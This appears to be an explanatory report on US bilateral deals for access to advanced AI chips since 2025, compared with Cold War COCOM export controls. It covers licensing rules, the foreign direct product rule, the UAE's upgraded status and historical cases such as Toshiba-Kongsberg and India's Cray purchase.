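# Bilateral deals for access to AI technology, compared with multilateral export controls, and their effect on how countries align

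## Why governments can trade access to advanced AI

Export controls are rules that forbid certain goods, software or know-how to leave a country without its government's permission. States have long used them to keep weapons and militarily useful technology from rivals. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Because so many governments want those chips, Washington can use permission to buy them as a bargaining tool. Since 2025 it has mostly made separate deals with individual buyers, above all the Arab states of the Gulf, rather than settling terms jointly with other supplier states, as Western countries did during the Cold War. These deals are based partly on the idea that a country that relies on American AI will stay closer to the United States in its foreign policy.

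### The chips and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training and running a neural network. The best-known designer is the American company Nvidia, and people debating policy often measure computing power in units of its H100, a chip from 2022. US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000. A single H100 has little strategic value, but an AI data centre powers and cools thousands of such chips and links them so that they can work on a single task.

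No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia designs them in the United States but has no factories, so it relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. According to MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and only TSMC and Samsung could produce at scale at 5 nanometres and below (the label for a recent generation of chips with finer circuits). Printing circuits that fine requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

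Steps like these are chokepoints because a buyer whom the supplier turns away cannot find another supplier for at least some years. A large market share alone does not create a chokepoint. Singapore holds 98% of the market for integrated assembly tools, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, but the guide also considers an input's complexity, value and role in production, since a simple tool is easier for a newcomer to copy than a lithography machine.

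A lesser-known part of the AI chip supply chain can be the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* estimates that four AI chip designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Memory was the tighter limit. All three memory makers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. During such a shortage, chips sold to one buyer are unavailable to others, so a government that approves a large foreign order is also deciding which buyers have to wait.

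### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A chip that TSMC makes for a customer in Malaysia may never touch American soil. US law covers it anyway, through the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set out how. (The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules.)

The version for advanced computing depends on how a chip was made and where it is going. The chip must be on the list of controlled types. It must also be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or contains at least one essential machine that is. These machines include testing equipment. Since advanced chip factories use American machines and design software, practically every advanced AI chip meets these conditions, whoever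 designed it. The November 2024 text covered destinations in certain groups of concern, plus any company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The scope has since become worldwide, and it stayed so in the latest revision of November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

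The United States expanded the foreign direct product rule in stages. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes a version aimed at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, followed by two extensions in 2022. The first targeted Russia and Belarus in February, less than 24 hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine. The second, later that year, covered Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added versions for foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

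The rule lets the United States impose alone some of the controls that a group of suppliers would otherwise have to agree on. But the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) calls broad use of it diplomatically and strategically risky, and notes that Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms sell chipmaking machines, could slow their cooperation or even roll back their own restrictions on China if Washington pushed them too hard.

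### Licences and country groups

A chip that falls under US export law can still be sold, but the seller may need a government licence for a particular export, for a re-export from one foreign country to another, or for a transfer within a country. Officials decide on applications under a published review policy, which may call for refusal by default (a "presumption of denial") or leave the outcome open (case-by-case review). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

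A licence can also carry terms. The US conditions for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, cap shipments of each product at 50% of what the seller ships to American customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. Officials can negotiate tighter or looser terms on volumes, users and security, which they could not do under an outright ban.

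Exporters can sell many goods without applying for a licence by using a licence exception, a standing permission for sales that meet set conditions. The buyer's country group largely determines whether an exception is available, and the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* describes this as the groups' primary use. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the groups in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Groups A:1 to A:4 largely follow the membership of four multilateral regimes, which cover conventional arms and dual-use goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supplies. Countries in A:5 get the most favourable treatment. Group B is a long list of ordinary trading partners. Group D covers countries of concern, with subgroups from D:1 (national security) to D:5 (US arms embargo), and a country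 can be in both B and D.

These lists change with politics. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) moved Venezuela from group B to D:1. Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026, a change that Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* links to a White House announcement in October 2025. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved it from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 in July 2026, and it is the only country in A:5 with no mark in any of the four regime columns. It was moved because of its relationship with Washington, while its neighbours Saudi Arabia and Qatar stayed in group D.

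Even under A:5, only the UAE's government agencies and companies on an approved list can receive advanced chips without a licence.

For AI chips, the groups also help determine who needs a licence. By mid-2026 BIS was enforcing the requirement only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, for unapproved buyers in the UAE, and for companies whose headquarters or parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In November 2026 it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion (chips, or the use of them, passing to someone the government has not approved). Morrison Foerster note that qualifying American companies operating in those countries are exempt. Since that month, a Malaysian company has therefore needed a licence to buy chips that a German company can generally buy without one.

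### Four things a buyer can get

"Access to AI" can mean owning the chips, renting time on them, holding a copy of a trained model, or using a service such as a chatbot. American law treats each differently.

Export controls apply to physical chips, but for years they did not cover renting chips through remote access. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country. A rule intended to close this gap followed in November 2026, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

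The new rule still controls access through the hardware. Chips need a licence when the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. An operator that starts with permitted customers and later rents capacity above the threshold to Chinese ones also needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Wiley read the rule as narrowing the old exemption without ending it.

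Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without its maker. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the worldwide rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. The November 2026 rule deleted that control. Customers of a finished service receive only the model's answers. BIS has historically held that no export takes place when foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology.

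These forms of access differ politically in how much the supplier can take back. Chips keep working after a dispute, even if spare parts and new deliveries stop, and nobody can recall a copied file of model weights. A cloud company, however, can cut off rented computing or a chatbot the same day. A government that wants lasting influence over a partner would therefore do better to rent than to sell, while a partner worried about being cut off has good reason to insist on hardware on its own soil.

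### Separate deals and common rules

A multilateral regime is a standing arrangement in which many supplier states agree on which exports to control and to whom. One example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members are listed in column A:1. A plurilateral arrangement involves a smaller, chosen group and is often less formal. In a bilateral access deal, one government permits exports of advanced AI technology, and the other accepts conditions or gives something in return. The January 2025 rule was unilateral because one government wrote it, even though it applied to every country.

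Carnegie Endowment analysts distinguish three aims that any policy on AI access has to balance: control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage over other states. Bilateral deals rely on leverage. The United States could ask for lower tariffs, higher military spending, lighter regulation of American technology companies, or divestment from China. The analysts suggest it should demand that the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip sectors. It might ask India to switch from Russian to American oil and gas. Only some of these demands concern where the chips end up, and a demand such as a tariff cut can benefit the United States without changing the partner's foreign policy.

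### What counts as alignment

A country's alignment is the degree to which its security, trade and technology policies follow those of a major power. (AI researchers use the same word for fitting AI systems to human aims.) Conduct that outsiders can check is better evidence of alignment than friendly communiqués. This conduct includes how a state votes at the United Nations, whose forces it hosts, where its money goes, whose telecoms and computing equipment it installs, and whether it imposes its own controls on the major power's rival.

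Some of these signs are more informative than others. Votes are easy to count and compare across decades, but states give up little by casting them, and most concern other matters. Replacing a Chinese telecoms network or refusing a Chinese investor costs real money, so it is better evidence of a state's priorities. The signs can also conflict. A state that hosts American troops and buys Chinese equipment is hedging, which means keeping useful ties with both powers so as not to depend on either.

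The reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security gave for favouring the UAE show how a supplier government judges alignment. They include the country's status since 2024 as a "Major Defense Partner", its help against Iran and Iran's allies, investment in the United States worth over $1 trillion, and its own export control system. China is not among them, so a state can evidently be close to Washington on one rival without any commitment on another. Several of these ties are older than the AI agreement of May 2025, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. The UAE may have received chips because it was already a partner, and if so, the partnership does not prove that supplying chips produces alignment. A better test is whether a recipient did something after the deal that it would not otherwise have done.

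### From the first controls to the 2026 repeal

The present arrangement took shape in about four years. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking, aimed at China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later, and in 2023 Washington also extended chip controls to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set out a worldwide licensing scheme on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and said it would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury describes the announcement as a press release about a planned repeal, although Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era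 AI export controls* (2025) reported it as a repeal, and the text stayed on the books. The United States and the UAE concluded their AI framework that same month, and further Gulf deals followed. The United States promoted the UAE to A:5 in July 2026, and on 19 November 2026 a new rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

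## How COCOM worked during the Cold War

From 1950 to 1994, officials from Western supplier countries met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to decide which goods they would all restrict for sale to communist countries. Some analysts who want common controls on technology for China today propose a new COCOM. The original had no treaty and no power to punish anyone, and at several points it depended on the United States pressuring individual countries or offering them favours.

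### A committee without a treaty

The United States began to require licences for exports to the Soviet bloc in 1948. This achieved little if a buyer could order the same machine from Britain or France, so the United States sought European cooperation. It agreed on the general direction with Britain and France, then held secret talks with other governments, several of which doubted that an embargo was legal or feared for their neutrality. COCOM began work on 1 January 1950. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technology, doubted that a written agreement had ever existed. More likely, the members simply promised to adopt the group's unanimous decisions in their own licensing rules.

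*The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) explains that the NATO countries relied on better weapons because they could not match the Soviet bloc's troop numbers and did not want to try. This lead would last only while the Soviet bloc could not buy the technology behind it. Much of that technology was dual-use (it had both civilian and military uses), so the controls had to cover much more than weapons.

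Seven countries started COCOM: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany, Canada, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Japan in 1953. By 1990 it had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the listed goods, did not join but cooperated quietly and somewhat unpredictably.

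Secrecy helped hold COCOM together. West German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it in public and parliaments would have to debate the embargo. But because COCOM had almost no formal status, it could not enforce anything, and in the 1980s it had a staff of 14.

### The lists

COCOM kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about weapons or nuclear materials. Most of the work concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. This list had three grades of control. Members did not sell items in the strictest grade, which were embargoed, unless the whole group granted an exception. They could sell goods in the second grade up to a fixed quantity. They could sell goods in the mildest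 grade as long as the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to COCOM.

The embargo list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Between March and August 1954 members cut it from 265 items to 170, and by 1976 it was down to 149. These counts, which OTA took from a study by Cupitt and McIntyre, are a rough measure of the embargo's scope, since one entry can cover a single tool or a whole class of machines.

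Members reviewed the list every few years. Any government could propose an addition or a deletion, and others could respond with counterproposals. A change needed everyone's consent, which meant only that nobody objected, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of US export controls. In 1978 COCOM agreed that an item was strategic if it was designed for military use, was unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, or belonged to a field in which the communist countries were so far behind that they could not catch up within a reasonable time if war came.

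The COCOM list was secret, but several members published national lists that were nearly identical. The American list marked the items that only the United States controlled, so anyone could remove those to work out the COCOM list. Allies constantly resented the extra American items, because the United States expected them to follow its stricter rules whenever they resold American goods.

### One request, from exporter to decision

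COCOM left licensing to its member governments. In 1977, for example, a French manufacturer that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet buyer would apply to the French government, which could refuse under French law. If French officials supported the sale, they would submit an exception request to COCOM in Paris, and each delegation would send it to its own government for review.

In Washington, the request went to the State Department, and then to a working group of officials from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. They looked at the machine's specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get something similar outside COCOM. If they disagreed, the case went to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. The delegates in Paris met every week and were supposed to decide within 18 days. If they could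 not, the case automatically got two more weeks, and the French could then extend it a week at a time. One objection was enough to block the request. If nobody objected, France issued the licence. If the French firm had imported the machine under an American licence, it also needed permission from the US Commerce Department, which treated the firm as if it were American.

The United States missed the deadlines more often than any other member. Government auditors who examined 76 requests from 1977 found that some American export officials did not know the deadlines existed. Foreign businessmen suspected that Washington was stalling to help their American competitors, though some accepted that its review process was simply slow.

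COCOM members approved nearly all requests for exceptions to the export controls. They rejected 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, with computers making up 63% of the 1977 total. American firms, which led the world in computers, accounted for about half of the approved requests, so the United States was both the strictest member and the one that most often asked for exceptions. The approval rate makes COCOM look laxer than it was, because governments kept some of their most awkward cases away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it dealt with other governments directly at the highest level.

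A government could also overrule the committee by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told OTA that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. That is a low number given that the committee's decisions were not legally binding, although a country could also cheat without declaring an exception.

Allies complained most about decisions the United States made alone. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed himself the following April, but the contract went to a French firm. This is backfilling, in which one supplier sells what another has refused to sell. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, COCOM's members agreed to propose no exceptions to the controls for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted, which ended the process that had allowed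 such sales.

### American aid and the Battle Act

In COCOM's first years, Western Europeans had a strong reason to cooperate with Washington. American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion in 1949, while the region's combined imports and exports with Eastern Europe were about $1.8 billion. The *Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act* (1951), usually called the Battle Act, made the threat of losing that aid explicit. The Senate passed it by 55 votes to 16, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on its history.

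Under the act, an American administrator drew up a list of embargoed goods. The United States had to stop military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly let these goods go to the Soviet bloc. The president could waive the penalty if stopping the aid would clearly harm American security, but not for arms or atomic materials, and he had to report each waiver to Congress with his reasons. The act also required him to invite countries that received no aid to cooperate, either in groups or individually. Congress was therefore pressing for bilateral arrangements less than two years after COCOM opened.

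No country ever lost its aid under the Battle Act. The threat may have worked, or Washington may not have wanted to carry it out. OTA describes an arrangement that supports the second explanation. When an ally wanted to sell something on the American list, COCOM could grant an exception, which the president could then cite as grounds for a waiver. The law threatened allies individually, but it operated through a committee in which they all had a vote. Allies knew, however, that the State Department would publish the details of every waiver, and this may have deterred some of them.

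The threat also weakened as Europe recovered. By 1955 American aid had fallen to about $2 billion, and Western Europe's trade with the East had passed it, at nearly $2.5 billion. Congress repealed the Battle Act in 1979, but COCOM lasted another 15 years, so aid cannot fully explain the allies' cooperation. When OTA interviewed officials in allied capitals in the late 1970s, it found other motives. Some West Germans valued COCOM because it restrained Japan, which felt less threatened by Eastern Europe. OTA thought Japan could use the list as a polite excuse to refuse Chinese or Soviet requests for ships or aircraft. A French official called COCOM useful for slowing technology transfer, though others in Paris dismissed it as a relic of the Cold War.

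### The break over China

During the Korean War, COCOM's members set up a separate committee for trade with China and North Korea, with a stricter list of restricted exports than the one for the Soviet Union. Diplomats called the gap the "China differential". It grew in 1954, when COCOM shortened the Soviet list but left China's unchanged. Britain, which wanted to sell to China, questioned the gap because the Soviet Union could buy British goods barred to China and pass them on.

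In November 1955 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, asked the British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, to hold off while American diplomats negotiated with the Chinese in Geneva, according to notes to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*. Britain and other members responded in part by using the exceptions procedure, which left the stricter list formally intact. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)*, warned Dulles that requests to ship embargoed goods to China had grown from $3 million in 1954 to more than $79 million in 1956. American officials knew that Britain had talked of acting alone, but the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations* expressed uncertainty about whether it would take such an extreme step.

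On 30 May 1957, after three more weeks of talks, the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would apply the same lists to China and the Soviet bloc. Kenneth Younger replied for the opposition that the talks had really gone on for more than three years, according to Hansard (1957), the record of parliament's debates. Lloyd expected most of the other members to follow Britain, and the separate China committee soon stopped operating. President Eisenhower did not fight to keep the stricter controls on China. The editors' notes to Macmillan (1957), *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, record that he told reporters within a week that he saw little advantage in them for the United States.

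COCOM's unanimity rule had worked in Washington's favour because any change to the list required American consent. But the rule could not make Britain keep enforcing controls it no longer believed in, and Britain rejected the extra controls on China. COCOM survived because Britain kept the rest. Dropping the extra controls brought Britain little commercial benefit, as its trade with China remained small.

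In 1985 the differential returned, this time in China's favor. The United States, which by then saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, persuaded COCOM to raise the level of equipment that members could sell China without a collective review above the limit for other communist countries. COCOM survived the change, although West German officials had warned in 1979 that special treatment for China might break it up.

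### The pipeline

Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. President Reagan responded by barring American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The controls were meant to make the pipeline harder to build, according to the Multinational Monitor (1987), which reported that opinion was divided on whether they had worked. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that made the equipment under American licences.

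Western European governments had lent money for the pipeline and wanted the gas. They told their companies to carry out the contracts, and Reagan dropped the sanctions in November 1982. He had tried to use American technology inside European products to impose a foreign policy that Europe did not share, much as the foreign direct product rule now lets Washington control chips made in Taiwan. His position was weaker because he had lifted the American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, which let American farmers sell to Moscow while he tried to stop European engineering firms from doing the same.

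The pipeline dispute damaged COCOM less than might be expected, perhaps because the ban was an American measure from the start. Members still held a high-level meeting in 1983 and spent part of it discussing the committee's shortage of staff, space and equipment, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) describes how a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB bought eight computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba. Four of the machines were two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes each and could shape ship propellers 30 feet across. Those four could move the tool along nine axes at once and the other four along five, but COCOM barred the sale of machines with more than two. Kongsberg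 Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied the control computers and software. All of the equipment went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where better propellers could make submarines quieter and harder to find.

Both companies had obtained permission from their governments. Toshiba Machine described its nine-axis machines as a permitted two-axis model, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for less capable equipment. COCOM had no inspectors to check these claims. According to one account, an employee of a small Japanese trading company exposed the scheme by writing to COCOM after trying to blackmail those involved. According to another, it came to light because the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

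National governments imposed the punishments, which were very uneven. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. The time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, so prosecutors could charge the company only over later shipments of parts and software. The judge fined it 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported in 1988. By then Japan had toughened its law to allow up to five years in prison. Norway closed down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

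Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer for the cameras. Reagan argued against punishing the two firms by law, blaming weak national control systems that he said allied governments had to repair (Reagan Library, 1987). In 1988 Congress still barred federal agencies from buying from the firms for three years. It also ordered sanctions of two to five years on any foreign firm that seriously harmed Western security by breaking COCOM-based rules, a provision that remained in the U.S. Code in 2025 (*Multilateral export control violations*). This let the United States punish foreign companies directly, without going through COCOM or the companies' own governments.

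The harm from the sale is uncertain. The Pentagon put the cost of undoing it at $1 billion or more, and some estimates reached $100 billion, but American officials disagreed about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the machines arrived. Norwegian investigators also named companies in France, West Germany and Italy as suspects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

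### Easier licences for outsiders

By the 1980s newly industrialising countries could make some of the goods on COCOM's lists. The members had to free those goods from control or persuade the new producers to adopt controls too. They divided up the countries to approach and asked each for the same five things:

- documents proving that an import had arrived where it was supposed to go
- control over the re-export of goods from COCOM countries
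- control over its own exports of listed goods
- cooperation with checks before a licence and after delivery
- help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones

In return, the United States offered easier licensing under section 5(k) of its Export Administration Act, granting it in stages as a country put the five elements in place. The National Academies published the dates, some of which show each country's progress by 1990.

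| Country | Sales to its government agencies under a general licence | Licence decisions normally within 15 days | Re-export to COCOM countries without US permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | July 1987 | – | – |
| Switzerland | August 1987 | August 1987 | July 1989 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | – | – |
| Austria | December 1987 | March 1988 | – |
| Finland | November 1988 | August 1987 | July 1989 |

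South Korea signed a memorandum in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and the first benefits were due only in late 1990.

These arrangements are the closest Cold War precedent for today's access deals. Each country changed its own laws in exchange for easier access to American technology. The United States made nearly all the offers because other COCOM members had little to offer. They rarely restricted sales of listed goods to friendly countries, so they had few restrictions to lift, and some disliked telling outsiders how to run their trade. COCOM as a whole gave third countries no economic reward for cooperating and no real penalty for refusing. The American reward was simpler licensing, so Washington could not simplify licensing for everyone without losing some of its bargaining power.

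The United States got a specific, checkable result, an export control system in a country that had lacked a satisfactory one. It did not ask Switzerland or Finland to give up neutrality.

### India and the Cray

The aims with India were more political. India belonged to no bloc, bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. *U.S. Policy Towards India and Pakistan* (1984), a secret White House directive, instructed officials to conclude a memorandum on technology transfer quickly and to look at easier technology transfers and arms sales as a way to reduce India's dependence on Moscow. The two governments concluded it that November. In May 1985 a minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that the memorandum covered everything on the American civilian and military control lists. The Los Angeles Times' *Ties With India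 Will Improve, U.S. Aide Says* reported that Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, went to Delhi and spoke of India as a power America might work with by the end of the century.

India wanted to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but the same machine could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. The talks stalled for a year over safeguards, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (December 1986). The United States first wanted Americans to operate the computer and to inspect it without warning. India refused both demands as an infringement of its sovereignty, and the American side reportedly gave way. India could also turn to Japan, which made supercomputers too, so the United States agreed ground rules with Japan for competing over the sale. It soon complained that Japan was not following them.

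In October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, India and the United States agreed on the sale of a $20 million supercomputer from the American company Cray. India had asked for the two-processor XMP-24 but got the single-processor XMP-14. A second agreement set guidelines for future computer sales. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, no country so close to the Soviet Union had bought such a machine before. When asked in parliament about the inferior model, the minister K. Natwar Singh said it used identical processors and met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). The computer was under direct American security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, *Fray over Cray*, 1996).

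There is little sign that the sale moved India away from Moscow. Three months after the agreement, India received a nuclear-powered submarine on lease from the Soviet Union. American trust in India did not last. Auerbach (1993) reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that a second Cray, worth $10 million, was sitting unwanted in the company's Wisconsin factory in March 1993 because of fears about nuclear weapons. The deal's achievements were narrower, in that India got its forecasts and the United States kept control over how a powerful computer was used in a country it did not fully trust.

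### How well it worked, and why it ended

Nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have built with free access to Western technology. A 1982 CIA report attributed about 70% of the militarily relevant Western technology the Soviet Union had acquired to Soviet intelligence services. That shows how much leaked, but also that the Soviets could not simply buy what they wanted. Stolen computers came without the maker's support and often without reliable manuals. The Pentagon, judging a policy it had pushed for, estimated that certain licence refusals in 1983 and 1984 had denied the Soviet Union savings of $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion. The National Academy of Sciences measured something different, the cost of controls to American exporters, and put it at $9.3 billion a year in 1987, a figure cited in IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*.

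Political scientists have mostly asked when the allies cooperated. In *Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno distinguishes economic warfare, which aims to weaken an enemy's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which covers only goods of military value. The allies accepted economic warfare for a few years around the Korean War, but after 1954 they would support only a strategic embargo. COCOM worked best when the United States accepted that limit and followed the rules itself. The many exceptions the United States requested in the 1970s and its pipeline ban fit his account well.

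Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) compares 99 cases of economic sanctions and finds that other states join more readily when the leading country bears real costs itself and an international institution is involved. By that standard, the pipeline ban was unlikely to win allied support, because the president who announced it had just reopened grain sales. The historian Tor Egil Førland attributes the 1954 cuts partly to Eisenhower, who favoured more trade with the Soviet bloc. Eisenhower later told his advisers that he had long thought most of the controls silly. The allies were therefore pushing against a divided US government, and the decline of American aid explains only part of the loosening.

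According to all of these accounts, COCOM needed a shared view of the threat, and after 1989 the threat disappeared. In June 1990 members relaxed the rules for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia and began to replace the industrial list with a shorter "core list". By 1992 they were discussing cooperation with the former Soviet republics. Western governments wanted to trade with Russia, so it was hard to keep a committee meant to deny it technology. Members agreed in late 1993 to close COCOM, and it ended on 31 March 1994. Each member kept the old controls at its own discretion, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report, until the looser Wassenaar Arrangement took over in 1996.

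## Why AI has no regime like COCOM

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in July 1996, has 42 members, including Russia. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, but they have no joint way to keep a technology from a particular rival. Western governments have therefore made narrower agreements, mostly about chipmaking machines, and have no common regime for AI chips. The United States tried to set worldwide terms on its own in January 2025, then dropped them before companies had to comply.

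### A looser successor

COCOM worked by consensus, so a single objection could block another member's sale. Wassenaar also works by consensus, but only for changes to its control lists. Each government decides for itself what to sell and to whom. Every six months, members tell each other which conventional arms they have delivered to non-members.

This design suited the 1990s. In the CEPA commentary *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation*, the technology policy specialist James Lewis traces Wassenaar to two initiatives of the first Bush administration, one on dual-use goods that terrorists might want and one on arms sales. He writes that it was also part of an American effort to draw Russia into a cooperative international order. China then made so little advanced technology that the founders could leave it out.

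The founding document of the Wassenaar Arrangement rules out using it as a new COCOM. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, points out that under this document the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Wassenaar is also slow, since members usually get one chance a year to add an item. Adding one can take three years, by which time chip designers have moved on to another generation.

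Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its objections have kept new controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment off the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. The other members cannot expel Russia, because no expulsion procedure exists and creating one would need Russia's vote. Expelling it would speed up updates to the lists, but the members' promise not to target any state would remain.

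However, few governments want to scrap Wassenaar. Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors*, a policy paper from a French think tank, calls the Wassenaar control list the foundation of European export controls. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel control similar goods, although they are not members. A government that left would have to rewrite part of its own law.

### Agreements outside Wassenaar

The United States restricted sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022 without its allies' agreement. An American official told Reuters soon afterwards that the controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join. Companies in the Netherlands and Japan, for example, could sell China the machines that American companies no longer could.

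In January 2023 the three governments reached what Rogowsky (2026) describes as a "mutual understanding" of each other's priorities. They made no formal commitment and never published the terms. The Netherlands issued a rule that June requiring licences for some advanced chipmaking equipment, and Japan did the same for 23 types of machine. The Dutch relied on an article of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security reasons, and Japan used a foreign trade law from 1949.

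The 2023 rules show that both governments could control goods that are not on the Wassenaar list, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* states that neither can. But they lacked most of the American export control powers, including an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule and a ban on selling a whole class of chip technology to one country. Their rules require a licence for each machine, and officials decide case by case.

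The Netherlands took a commercial risk by joining. ASML earned about 15% of its revenue in China, and China's ambassador in The Hague warned that his country would not simply accept the restrictions. According to Rogowsky, Dutch officials worried that theirs would be the only EU government openly targeting China, and they pressed for a common European approach so that China could not single out the Netherlands for retaliation.

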